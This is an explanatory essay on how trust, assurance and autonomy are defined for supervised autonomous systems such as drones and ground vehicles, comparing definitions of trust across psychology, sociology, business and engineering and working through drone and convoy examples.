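# Defining trust, assurance and autonomy as separate design terms for supervised autonomous systems

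## The supervised system and the three proposed definitions

A supervised autonomous system is a machine that carries out delegated tasks on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. Examples include a drone that inspects a pipeline beyond its operator's sight and a delivery robot that picks its own route through a town while someone at a control desk follows its progress. The person who monitors the machine is the supervisor (engineers also say operator or user). An intervention is any act by which the supervisor approves, corrects, redirects or stops the machine during the task.

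Engineers describe what passes between the supervisor and the machine with the words trust, assurance and autonomy, all of which have several meanings. One proposal, which grew largely out of work at the University of Colorado Boulder, gives each word a single meaning for the purposes of design:

- Trust is the supervisor's willingness to depend on the system although it may fail.
- Assurance is a property or behaviour of the system that raises or lowers that trust.
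- Autonomy is operation with reduced human intervention over extended periods.

Under these definitions, trust is a property of the person, assurance is a property of the machine, and autonomy describes how the two complete the task.

### Between driving a machine and leaving it alone

Under manual control, a person makes every decision that the machine executes. Someone steering a wheeled robot by joystick, for example, watches the camera picture and chooses each turn, many times a minute. Under supervisory control, the machine senses, chooses and moves by itself, while the supervisor works more slowly and at a higher level, setting goals and limits and making corrections. An unattended robot may take the same turns as a supervised one, but nobody is in a position to notice that its plan has gone wrong or to change it.

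Real systems fall at various points between these cases. According to the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, many standards set out levels that run from full human control, through shared decisions and handovers, to full autonomy. A University of Queensland text describes two ways to place an aircraft on such a range, by how often the pilot needs to intervene or by the kind of instruction the aircraft accepts. The instruction "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" leaves far more to the machine than a list of coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. A system can also move along the range during a mission, since a supervisor may switch off the autonomous functions and drive by remote control.

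A supervisor answers for work that an autonomous system does, often out of sight, and must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue. The difficulties that *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* lists include platforms that fly beyond visual range and sensor data that are hard to decipher. The system's abilities can also be hard to predict. People who have watched a colleague do one thing can usually guess what else the colleague can do, but Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that this skill does not carry over to autonomous systems, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. A robot that has just got through a difficult junction may get stuck at an easy one.

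### Who defined what, and when

*User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, an undated description of a University of Colorado Boulder research project by Eric Frew, Nisar Ahmed, Dale Lawrence and Brian Argrow, observes that engineers expect to certify autonomous machines against process standards. This is very hard when a machine's behaviour is non-deterministic and its surroundings are complex. Yet people get licences to operate complex systems after fairly sparse tests, which is tolerable partly because of a certain level of trust in human operators. The investigators wanted to know how a user's trust in a machine develops and how design could foster it. They called trust and assurance "nebulous concepts with multiple meanings", so they had to define both terms before developing design principles.

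Assurance has the clearest history of the three terms. Israelsen traced the word's use in this setting to a 1984 workshop report on supervisory control by Thomas Sheridan and Robert Hennessy. He credited the first formal definition to *Assurances for Enhanced Trust in Autonomous Systems*, a paper by Austin Lillard with Frew, Argrow, Lawrence and Ahmed. The date of that paper is uncertain. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, cited it as a 2016 submission to the robotics conference IROS. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a rewritten version of the same survey, placed it in the 2015 Fall Symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. That event had six symposia, and the contents list for the one closest in theme, AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, does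 not include the paper.

Israelsen's account supports attributing only three things to Lillard and his co-authors: they defined assurance, described how it relates to trust between people and autonomous systems, and used part of a model of trust that the management scholars Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany had built for online commerce. Their exact wording cannot be inferred from Israelsen's definition, because he said he had extended theirs to make it more general. His 2017 version defines an assurance as "A property or behavior of an AIA that affects a user's trust", where an AIA is an artificially intelligent agent, a category broad enough to include a bottle-capping machine. He added that the effect may be an increase or a decrease in trust.

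In 2018 Israelsen and Ahmed called assurance in this sense "soft" to distinguish it from hard assurance, the structured evidence engineers use to show that a system meets its specification. Their article drawing this distinction appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in January 2019.

The short definition of trust took longer to develop. In 2017, Israelsen adapted McKnight's work to define trust generally as a psychological state in which someone "willingly and securely becomes vulnerable, or depends on, a trustee", having considered the trustee's characteristics. He doubted that any succinct definition would satisfy all the psychologists, sociologists and business scholars who define trust differently. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) defines trust simply as the willingness to depend.

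The definition of autonomy as reduced human intervention over extended periods is the least well sourced of the three, and who first worded it that way is unconfirmed. In the published survey, Israelsen and Ahmed treated autonomy as something a user delegates to a machine, which is self-directed and self-sufficient to the extent that it can meet the user's goals, plans and constraints by whatever means. Israelsen and colleagues came closer to the proposed wording with "varying levels of autonomy, requiring differing levels of human intervention", but they did not mention duration. Delegation and reduced intervention are related, since a fully delegated task should need few interventions. They still differ, because the amount of intervention depends on how the task goes after the supervisor has delegated it.

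### The feedback loop

Israelsen drew the relation between user and machine as a cycle. Suppose it starts with the supervisor's trust, or willingness to depend on the machine. That trust influences whether the supervisor accepts the machine's plan, demands a new one, gives it a harder task or takes over the controls. These trust-related behaviours direct the system because they amount to commands and permissions. The system then acts, and may also report on what it is doing. The supervisor's trust rises or falls in response to the system's actions and any reports, and the new level of trust influences the next decision.

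In this scheme, an assurance can affect the supervisor's behaviour only by changing the supervisor's trust. McKnight and Chervany allowed an online shop's interventions to affect a customer's behaviour directly. Israelsen rejected this for machines, arguing that no change in trust can force a person to act and that the human should not be a puppet. A lock that prevents the supervisor from taking over would change what the supervisor does, but it is not an assurance insofar as it only removes an option.

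The cycle does not explain everything a supervisor does, so Israelsen and Ahmed drew a separate arrow for behaviour that serves the task and has little to do with trust. For example, a supervisor may recall a vehicle because headquarters has cancelled the mission, so a recall does not always indicate a loss of trust. They also left out any trust the machine might have in its user, so the cycle covers only the user's trust.

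Information flows around the loop intermittently. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) suggests representing updates as occurring only when an error exceeds a set threshold. This kind of sampling could replace asking people at regular intervals how much they trust the machine. It also fits ordinary supervision fairly well, where long uneventful periods end in a surprise.

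### The vehicle and its pursuer

The group's recurring example is an unmanned ground vehicle that must leave a road network before a pursuer catches it. In the fuller version by Israelsen and Ahmed, the vehicle leads a small convoy with an important passenger. The pursuer's location is unknown, and the roadside sensors that help estimate it cover only parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms. At each step the vehicle can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Some routes take much longer but let the vehicle locate the pursuer before heading for the exit, while quicker routes leave the pursuer's location uncertain.

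A human supervisor watches all this without knowing in detail how the vehicle works. The supervisor can question the vehicle's actions, shift its stance between "aggressive" and "conservative", and pass on information about the pursuer.

The planner inside the vehicle can treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The vehicle keeps a probability for each place where the pursuer might be and revises these probabilities as sensor reports arrive. Its policy is a rule that assigns an action to every such set of probabilities, and the ideal policy gives the highest utility on average. This average matters for trust because even an ideal policy will sometimes lead the convoy to the pursuer, so a single capture or escape does not show whether the planner is good.

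Suppose the vehicle proposes the quick route and reports a 70 per cent chance of escape. The supervisor, with the passenger in mind, switches the stance to conservative. The vehicle now proposes the slow route, with an 85 per cent chance of escape, and the supervisor approves it. Halfway along, the vehicle reports an unexpected sensor reading. The supervisor has heard from another source that the pursuer has turned north, and enters the correction.

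Trust in this episode is the supervisor's willingness to rely on the vehicle's planning and its handling of sensor data while the passenger's safety is at stake. Trust is a state of mind, and the approval is only a sign of it, since a supervisor with no time to think might approve a plan they trust very little. The change of stance, the approval and the correction are trust-related behaviours. The two escape probabilities and the report of an odd reading are assurances. The vehicle's driving is also an assurance if seeing it makes the supervisor more or less willing to depend on the vehicle.

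Autonomy is the stretch of driving that the vehicle manages between the supervisor's interventions. The same planner on the same roads would have had much less autonomy if the vehicle had requested approval at every junction, or if a nervous supervisor had kept intervening. The Queensland text calls autonomy quite independent of users' beliefs and attitudes. This is true if autonomy is measured by the interventions a system needs, but the interventions a supervisor makes also depend on trust.

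McGinley and Ahmed describe a measure related to the reported chance of success. It uses the spread of total scores that the vehicle predicts for its policy and the minimum score that the user would accept. The average surplus above the minimum is divided by the average shortfall below it, and a logistic function maps the result on to a bounded scale. If eight runs in ten finish 10 points above the minimum and two finish 20 points below, the average surplus over all ten runs is 8, the average shortfall is 4, and the ratio is 2. If the minimum rises by 5 points, the ratio drops to 0.8. The report is then much less favourable, and the supervisor's trust may well fall, even though the vehicle has not changed.

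### "Make the vehicle more trusted"

If a customer asked the engineers to make this vehicle more trusted, three teams could end up working toward different goals, even though the request sounds like a single requirement.

A team that interpreted the requirement as being about trust would work on the supervisors and could leave the vehicle unchanged. The team might give supervisors practice runs, let them see the vehicle cope with false alarms, and then check whether they had become more willing to send it out with a passenger. A team that interpreted the requirement as being about assurance would change what the vehicle shows, such as the escape probability, the warning about odd readings, or an explanation for a detour. If the customer was really complaining that supervisors have to step in every few minutes, the requirement is about autonomy, and the team would improve the planner or add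 sensors so that the vehicle could run longer without help.

Any of these teams can succeed while the customer's problem remains. A better planner that reports nothing may leave supervisors as wary as before. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, makes the general point that a system may deserve dependence without inspiring it, and that users may trust a system that does not deserve it. Practice runs on easy roads could create such undeserved trust. If the convoy's true chance of escape is poor, an accurate report from the assurance team should make the supervisor less willing to depend on the vehicle. That report would work as an assurance under Israelsen's definition but breach the requirement as the customer wrote it.

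McGinley and Ahmed recount an experiment that shows how much the choice of target can matter. The Colorado group paid 255 people online to supervise a delivery truck that had to cross a road network where a bandit roamed. Each participant chose 30 times whether to send the truck or hold it back. A delivery earned one point, a capture lost one, and holding back lost a quarter of a point. If the truck gets through with probability *p*, sending it earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than losing a quarter of a point whenever *p* is above 0.375. A good supervisor would therefore sometimes send a truck that was more likely to fail than to get through.

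Some participants saw the truck's reports of its own confidence and others did not. The reports had a strong positive effect on scores, a weaker one on the trust that participants stated in a questionnaire, and hardly any on the time they took to decide. In a model where assurance affects behaviour only through trust, the larger effect on scores needs explaining. The questionnaire may have measured trust too coarsely. It seems at least as likely that the reports made people readier to depend on the truck when this was warranted and less ready when it was not, so that their decisions improved a good deal while their overall trust changed only a little. An engineer who was asked to make the truck "more trusted", and who judged the reports by the questionnaire alone, would have seen only a modest benefit.

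## What trust means in psychology, sociology, business and engineering

The Colorado proposal uses "trust" to mean willingness to depend, but the word has many other meanings. In *The Meanings of Trust* (1996), McKnight and Chervany found scholars using it for personality traits, beliefs about other people, actions, and the safeguards that banking regulations provide. Computer security engineers use it for parts of a machine, whether or not anyone has an opinion about those parts. Designers of supervised systems have borrowed from nearly all these fields, so a requirement or questionnaire may use the word in a sense its author did not intend.

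Bigley and Pearce (1998), in *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science*, found that social scientists almost always discuss trust in situations where one party is vulnerable to another. They doubted that this common theme could yield one useful definition, because some writers use "trust" to mean a readiness to become vulnerable and others use it to mean being vulnerable.

### A trait, and a move in a game

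Julian Rotter, an American psychologist, defined trust in 1967 as an expectation that one can rely on the word, promise or statement of another person or group. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that Rotter's questionnaire measures a general outlook that people carry from one situation to the next, rather than an opinion of a particular person. Respondents judge, for example, whether it is wise to be cautious with strangers until they have shown that they deserve trust, and whether parents usually keep their promises. Erik Erikson, who studied how identity forms, wrote similarly of "a sense of basic trust", a pervasive attitude towards oneself and the world. McKnight and Chervany give the example of an employee who generally trusts new people and so trusts his new boss, even if he knows nothing about the boss.

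Rotter expected this trait to matter most among strangers and to matter less as people got to know each other. He also thought that it formed early in life and stayed fairly fixed afterward. In 1993, the political theorist Russell Hardin saw more room for change, but he argued that distrustful people avoid joint ventures and so miss the good experiences that might have made them less distrustful. Bigley and Pearce suggest testing the two views against each other, for instance by having people work with unfamiliar colleagues on a series of projects.

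The social psychologist Morton Deutsch studied trust in the interaction between two parties. He and others used laboratory games in which both players gain if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses. Cooperating exposes a player to the other's choice, and researchers in this tradition usually counted it as trust. By changing the rules, they found that players trusted more readily when the initial rewards were small, when neither could threaten the other, and when they could communicate well.

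The method is weak because people also cooperate for reasons other than trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a coworker he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for harming him. An observer who saw only the cooperation would wrongly record it as trust.

### Rules, institutions and bets

Sociologists have tended to place trust outside the individual. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert argued in 1985 that trust cannot be reduced to a personal characteristic. In 1987, Susan Shapiro defined it as a social relationship in which people, "for whatever reason or state of mind", hand resources, authority or responsibility to someone who will act on their behalf, in return for an uncertain future benefit. Savers with money in a bank are in such a relationship even if they never think about the bank. Since savers can seldom check what the bank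 does, Shapiro drew attention to what she called guardians of trust, such as procedural rules, selection criteria and devices that spread risk.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence by whether the person has considered an alternative. Someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never thinks of taking one, has confidence. Trust involves choosing one course over others while knowing that other people may disappoint you. By this test, a supervisor who has stopped thinking about taking over from a machine has confidence in it rather than trust, although most engineers would call that supervisor extremely trusting.

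Trust in procedures can be dangerously misplaced. McKnight and Chervany give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. The day before the launch, a NASA manager objected to making cold weather a launch criterion, arguing that the existing criteria had always worked. There had been twenty-four successful launches by then. On this reading, he had come to trust the list of criteria, and therefore trusted the shuttle.

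McKnight and Chervany cite Oliver Williamson for the economist's view that trust is a rational choice. In 1993, however, Williamson argued that most commercial dealings involve calculated risk, and that the word trust should be kept for close personal relations. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and James Coleman gave the plainest statements of trust as calculation. For Gambetta, one agent trusts another when it judges the other likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that cooperation is worth considering. Coleman compared the decision to placing a bet. If the other party proves trustworthy with probability *p*, bringing a gain *G*, and otherwise causes a loss *L*, trusting is worthwhile on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

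Coleman's best-known case is the diamond dealers in London and New York who make large deals on a spoken agreement. They can do this because news of a cheat would quickly reach everyone the cheat hoped to trade with. Treating trust as a calculation explains the dealers well but is less convincing for old friends, and Bigley and Pearce report a long dispute over how far emotion enters into trust once people know each other.

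### Willingness and attitude

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, written for organisations, is close to the one proposed for supervised machines. They define trust as a party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. In 1998 Denise Rousseau and three colleagues similarly defined trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour.

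In the model by Mayer and colleagues, trust depends partly on a person's general propensity to trust, much like Rotter's trait, and partly on how that person sees the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. These three perceptions can vary separately. A junior employee may be sure that a senior manager is skilled and honest but still hide a mistake, because the manager has no particular attachment to the employee and might use the information for the company's benefit. Predictability alone is not enough for trust, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring it.

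A manager who is willing to give a subordinate an important account trusts the subordinate, but takes a risk only when handing the account over. Mayer and colleagues propose that the manager does so when trust exceeds the perceived risk. The result then changes the manager's view of the subordinate's ability, benevolence and integrity, and therefore how much the manager trusts the subordinate when making the next decision. Israelsen's cycle of trust, behaviour and assurance has much the same structure.

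Two parts of the model are hard to apply to machines. First, the other party must appear to act "with volition toward the trustor". A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain, because it is not a party to a relationship. An inspection drone is an intermediate case, since it chooses its route but presumably wants nothing. Second, Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk. Monitoring is a supervisor's job, so on a strict reading supervision would leave little room for trust. It seems more sensible to treat this as a matter of degree, since supervisors differ in how closely they watch and how much damage could occur before they noticed it.

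Engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying trust because people often relied on automation at the wrong times. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person, which avoids the difficulty about volition.

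Lee and See examine how well trust matches what the automation can do, because both too much and too little trust cause problems. They call this match calibration, an idea they trace to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work, among others. Mayer and colleagues mainly examine what makes trust rise or fall. Calibration is usually more useful to an engineer whose machine has known faults.

### "Trusted" in computer security

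In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may read, change or control what. An example is the part of an operating system that checks passwords, since a flaw in it may let a stranger read everyone's files.

In security engineering, a component is trusted if its position in the design means that a single fault in it can defeat the whole security policy, even if its users have never heard of it or its programmers know that it is full of errors. It is trustworthy only if it deserves that position. Security engineers try to keep trusted components few and small, because each one adds another way for the policy to fail. A security engineer could therefore understand a request to make a system "more trusted" as a request to make it more dangerous.

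### Sixty definitions compared

McKnight and Chervany collected 60 articles and books that define trust. They chose each work either because other scholars cited it or because its definition was unusual. They left out works that adopted someone else's definition or never gave one. Of the 60 works, 18 came from management and communication, 19 from sociology, economics and political science, and 23 from psychology and social psychology.

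They then sorted the definitions by what kind of thing each took trust to be, allowing a work to count in more than one category. Beliefs were the most common, in 27 works, followed by expectations (23), behaviour (20) and feelings such as security (19). Intentions appeared in nine, social structures in seven, dispositions in five and attitudes in three. The average work used 1.9 categories, and 36 of the 60 used more than one, so disagreement between disciplines does not fully explain the variety.

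McKnight and Chervany deliberately included unusual definitions, so their review was bound to find variety, and its counts do not show how often a typical researcher uses each meaning. Even so, the counts give little support to the vocabulary proposed for supervised systems. Willingness to depend is classed as an intention, and only nine works mentioned intentions. The attitude that Lee and See later chose belongs to the smallest category. Usage may have been changing, however. McKnight and Chervany separately examined five newer works, including one by Mayer and colleagues, and four of the five defined trust at least partly as an intention.

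Half of the 60 works also named qualities that the trusted person must appear to have, with an average of 2.7 qualities each. McKnight and Chervany sorted the 80 mentions into 16 groups, among them competence, honesty, openness and personal attraction. Researchers often chose qualities that suited the setting they studied, such as dynamism in public speakers or benevolence in superiors dealing with subordinates. Most of the groups could be merged into four broader ones: benevolence (34 mentions), honesty (19), competence (16) and predictability (six). The remaining five mentions did not fit any of these.

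These proportions reflect a literature about people. Nearly two thirds of the mentions concern goodwill or honesty, which a drone has only figuratively, if at all. Little more than a quarter concern competence or predictability, which a drone can plainly have. McKnight and Chervany (2000) later accepted in *What is Trust?* that people may trust things for only some of these qualities. They wrote that someone may believe the economy to be predictable, but that it is hard to picture it having integrity. An engineer who borrows a questionnaire about trust between colleagues can expect some of its items to make little sense when applied to a drone.

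The review also examined trust in ordinary English, using three large dictionaries. Random House gave 24 definitions of trust, Oxford 18 and Webster's nine, an average of 17. The average was 4.7 for cooperation, confidence and predictability, three words that Mayer and colleagues had carefully separated from trust. Of the words compared, only "love" and "like" generally had more definitions than trust.

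This comparison supports the claim that "trust" is vague, but less strongly than one might think from the numbers. "Trust" is both a noun and a verb, while the three words with short entries are only nouns. Several of the definitions in Webster's concern financial trusts or legal duties, and one is archaic, so people are unlikely to confuse these with a supervisor's opinion of a robot.

People in one organisation can still mean different things by "trust". Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people with experience of defence and security work, including pilots, regulators and designers. Some described trust as complete and unquestioned, one saying "I trust something because I'm told to." Others saw it as conditional, growing or shrinking with use. A third group based it on their ability to understand and control the system. Less senior people,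 often in land forces, leaned towards unquestioned trust, and pilots towards keeping control. Ten interviews cannot show how common each view is, and the interviewers offered this grouping only as an illustration. But if a pilot and a soldier both report "high trust" in the same machine, the pilot may mean that they can take over at any moment, while the soldier may mean that they don't need to be able to.

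### From beliefs to intentions to behaviour

McKnight and Chervany did not try to pick a winner among these meanings. In 1996 they gave separate names to six things that people call trust:

- Dispositional trust is a consistent tendency to trust people across many situations.
- System trust is a belief that impersonal structures, such as regulations, guarantees or contracts, make success likely, or that the situation is normal and in proper order.
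- Trusting beliefs are confident beliefs that a particular person is benevolent, honest, competent or predictable.
- A situational decision to trust is a settled intention to depend on whoever is involved whenever a certain kind of situation arises.
- Trusting intention is willingness to depend on a particular person in a given situation with a feeling of relative security, even though the outcome may be bad.
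- Trusting behaviour is the act of depending on that person voluntarily.

The last of these result from the others. McKnight and Chervany borrowed the sequence from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who held that beliefs lead to intentions and intentions to behaviour. A patient who believes that a surgeon is competent becomes willing to have the operation, and then signs the consent form. Beliefs about the surgeon are the main source of this willingness, but it can also come from sources that require no opinion about the surgeon. The patient may rely on the hospital's licence, which is system trust, or may have decided long ago that trusting doctors in emergencies gives better results.

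Disposition can make people willing to depend on the surgeon in two ways. People who think others are generally trustworthy tend to think the surgeon is too, and that belief makes them willing. Other people assume only that they will do better by treating people as reliable. This makes them willing without improving their opinion of the surgeon's skill.

The 2000 version analysed 65 works and reduced the scheme to four constructs: disposition to trust, institution-based trust, trusting beliefs and trusting intention. It dropped trusting behaviour because the forms it takes, such as cooperation and sharing information, already had names. *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001) traces disposition mainly to psychology, institution-based trust to sociology, and beliefs and intentions mainly to social psychology. The scheme thus treats the disciplines'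 definitions as causes and effects of one another, so a researcher can ask how strongly one influences the next.

In 1996 the links were largely theoretical, and McKnight and Chervany called for tests. By 2000 they reported empirical support for treating the four constructs as separate, but cautioned that finer subdivisions might not be distinguishable in every study.

Lee and See use a similar sequence with one more step, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. They define trust as the attitude. Operators may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They argue that if trust meant the intention or the behaviour, researchers could mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust. McKnight and Chervany left attitudes out because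 few trust scholars used them and because beliefs and intentions had predicted people's behaviour better. Both arguments are sound. Lee and See's definition suits a researcher who wants to separate trust from everything else that affects reliance, while defining trust as an intention suits someone who mainly wants to predict what a supervisor will do next.

*Trust Us* connects the two most cited definitions by proposing that people weigh trust as an attitude against perceived risk to arrive at trust as an intention. This changes the older model by Mayer and colleagues, in which people weigh the willingness itself against perceived risk and the outcome is an action. An experiment that raises the stakes should therefore lower trust under the first scheme and leave it unchanged under the second, even if every participant behaves the same way.

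### One supervisor and one drone

Suppose a new supervisor is overseeing a drone as it inspects a pipeline out of her sight. The wind is rising, the drone proposes to continue, and she lets it. Every meaning of trust applies here in some way, but the drone's designer can influence some of them much more than others.

| Meaning of trust | What it is in this case | What the designer can change |
|---|---|---|
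| Personality trait | She tends to give newcomers the benefit of the doubt | Nothing, since she brought the trait with her |
| Move between two parties | She lets the drone continue when she could recall it | The conditions, for example by starting with short, cheap flights |
| Social structure | The aviation authority has approved the flights and an insurer covers them | The evidence, though the authority and the insurer decide |
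| Calculated bet | She weighs the value of the inspection against the cost of a crash | The odds, her estimate of them and some of the stakes |
| Trusting belief | She thinks that the drone can cope with wind | The drone's performance and what she learns about it |
| Attitude | She expects the drone to help her finish the job | The information on which her expectation rests |
| Willingness to depend | She is ready to leave it flying although it may crash | Her reasons for being willing, but not her decision |
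| Trusted component | Software that keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace | Which component has this role, and how it works |

The designer cannot change the supervisor's personality but can allow for it. If Rotter was right, differences between trusting and wary supervisors should be largest in the first few flights and shrink as they get to know the drone. A trial that compares two displays on the first morning may therefore pick up differences between the people who happened to see each one. Giving the supervisors practice first, or measuring how trusting they are beforehand, would reduce the problem.

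The bet shows why it matters which meaning a designer has in mind. Say that a completed inspection is worth £500 and a crash costs £9,500. Continuing the flight pays on average only if the chance of a safe flight is above 95 per cent. The supervisor puts it at 92 per cent, so by this calculation alone she would recall the drone. If the designer then fits a cheaper airframe that cuts the cost of a crash to £4,500, the threshold drops to 90 per cent and she would let the drone continue. In Coleman's sense, she now trusts a drone she did not trust before. Her belief in its competence has not changed, so Mayer and colleagues would say that her trust is the same and the perceived risk has fallen.

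If the designer removed the recall button, the supervisor would have to depend on the drone every time. McKnight and Chervany would not count this as trusting behaviour, because they require the dependence to be voluntary.

The airspace software is a trusted component if its failure would let the drone break the rules about where it may fly, regardless of what the supervisor thinks of the software. If a designer moved the airspace check from a small separate unit into the main flight program, the whole program would become a trusted component, and an error almost anywhere in it might send the drone over an airport.

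## Trust as willingness to depend

The Colorado definition of trust shortens McKnight and Chervany's definition of trusting intention, a willingness to depend that they placed between beliefs and behaviour. They drew the five elements of trusting intention from earlier work on trust: possible bad consequences, dependence, felt security, a specific situation, and a lack of reliance on control. Taken literally, the last element implies that people who supervise a machine do not trust it.

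### The five elements

The drone inspecting a pipeline in a rising wind may crash, and without some such risk its supervisor would have no need to trust it. McKnight and Chervany do not specify how large the risk must be. People who depend on the same machine may face different risks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which also makes risk a precondition of trust, gives the example of a program that scores credit applications. A loan officer who depends on the score may lend to someone who defaults, while an applicant may miss out on a loan they deserve.

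The supervisor depends on the drone to carry out an inspection she needs. McKnight and Chervany connect dependence with power, which the sociologist Richard Emerson described as the other side of dependence. Being willing to depend on someone means being willing to give them some power over the outcome. The drone's next manoeuvre may determine whether the supervisor has to explain a crash, even though the drone has no use for such power.

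Felt security means that the supervisor is comfortable depending on the drone. McKnight and Chervany note that the word "trust" goes back to the Old Norse *traust*, a feeling of security. A supervisor who leaves the drone flying while dreading a crash does not have a trusting intention in their sense. The short Colorado definition does not include felt security, so under it she would count as trusting the drone. The difference could matter in practice, because an anxious supervisor is probably quicker to take over when the wind gusts.

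Trusting intention is also specific to a situation. People trust a doctor to treat an illness but not to fly an airliner. Similarly, the supervisor may be willing to depend on the drone over open fields in daylight but not over a motorway at night. A single score for her "trust in the drone" would hide this difference.

Finally, a trusting person's willingness to depend on someone must not rest on control over them. McKnight and Chervany cite the political scientist William Riker, who argued that people with power over others do not need to trust them because they can coerce them. McKnight and Chervany therefore do not count "deterrence-based trust", in which one person relies on another's fear of punishment, as trust.

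### Why an intention?

To predict whether a supervisor will take over, an engineer could ask about the supervisor's beliefs, feelings or intentions, or record what she does. McKnight and Chervany preferred an intention to a belief because beliefs are too remote from behaviour to predict it well every time. Two supervisors may each believe that their drone has a 95 per cent chance of finishing safely, but only the one whose drone is over an empty field may be willing to leave it alone. Feelings have the same weakness, since someone can feel calm about a drone and still see no reason to use it.

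Acts are easier to observe but harder to interpret. McKnight and Chervany list 13 kinds of behaviour that researchers had taken as signs of trust, including sharing information, entering informal agreements and relaxing the rules that someone else must follow. They treat each as an indicator of trusting behaviour rather than the whole of it. A supervisor who leaves the drone flying may trust it, or she may be busy with another aircraft. Acts also come too late when a designer wants to know before a flight whether the supervisor will accept the drone's plan.

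Intentions can still be a misleading measure of trust, partly because of the workload and self-confidence that worried Lee and See. In 2000, McKnight and Chervany divided trusting intention into willingness to depend and the "subjective probability of depending", which is a person's own forecast of whether they will depend on the other party. In an understaffed control room, a supervisor with ten drones may be almost certain that she will leave one of them alone, because she has no time to do anything else, yet be very unwilling to depend on it. If a questionnaire asked only what she expected to do, she would seem to trust the drone a great deal.

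### Adapting the definition to machines

McKnight and Chervany wrote about trust between people, but in 2000 they suggested that others could modify their constructs for what they called "thing-trusting". Israelsen and Ahmed did so, defining trusting intention as the extent to which someone is willing to depend, or intends to depend, on a machine "even though one cannot control its every action".

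Besides changing the trusted party, this wording leaves out the feeling of security, although Israelsen and Ahmed's general definition of trust keeps the word "securely". It also weakens the condition on control. McKnight and Chervany required that the person's willingness not rest on control, whereas Israelsen and Ahmed require only that control be incomplete. Every supervisor of an autonomous machine meets this weaker condition, because a machine is not autonomous if its supervisor controls its every action.

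Israelsen and Ahmed present all the components of McKnight's scheme as possible targets for design, but they concentrate on competence, predictability and situational normality.

A designer could improve a supervisor's view of the drone's competence by showing her how it has performed in similar winds. Predictability concerns whether she can forecast the drone's actions, good or bad. A drone that always brakes late is predictable, and she can plan around the fault once she knows about it.

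Situational normality is the belief that success is likely because the situation is normal or favourable. McKnight and Chervany illustrate it with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which a man mentioned having a flat tyre and became hostile when the experimenter asked what he meant. They interpret this as a breakdown of trust caused by a question that made no sense. A drone's unexplained detour could similarly weaken a supervisor's trust. A message that the wind is within the range encountered on earlier test flights might reassure her.

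All three targets are beliefs, so the supervisor may remain unwilling for other reasons, such as a bad experience with a different drone.

### The supervisor with a camera

McKnight and Chervany explain the element about control with the example of a supervisor who monitors an employee by video camera. The supervisor depends on the camera to make sure the employee behaves properly, and so is not willing to depend on the employee. In McKnight and Chervany's terms, the supervisor is controlling the employee and does not trust them. The same reasoning seems to apply to someone whose job is to watch a drone.

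Others make a similar distinction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of several disciplines, reports that philosophy treats the absence of monitoring as essential to trust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who held that people who keep "the ultimate judgment" about how far to trust someone do not really trust that person. A supervisor who can override a drone at any time keeps this kind of judgement.

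The camera example only partly applies to machines. A camera shows the manager what an employee is doing and also gives the employee a reason to behave. McKnight and Chervany define control as an attempt to secure a desired outcome by influencing someone, which fits a camera that deters misconduct. Watching a drone does not by itself make it fly better. The supervisor controls the drone through the commands she can send, and watching helps her decide when to send them. The conflict with trust therefore depends on whether she would be willing to leave the drone alone if she could not send commands.

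### Can she trust what she supervises?

One reply is that the supervisor trusts the drone with whatever she does not watch. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) offers an example from programming, comparing two ways of using an AI agent that writes a patch, or small change to a program. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it can catch a mistake, but if the agent adds it without review, a subtle error may go unnoticed until the program fails in use. Although the patch is the same, the developer depends on the agent much more in the second case.

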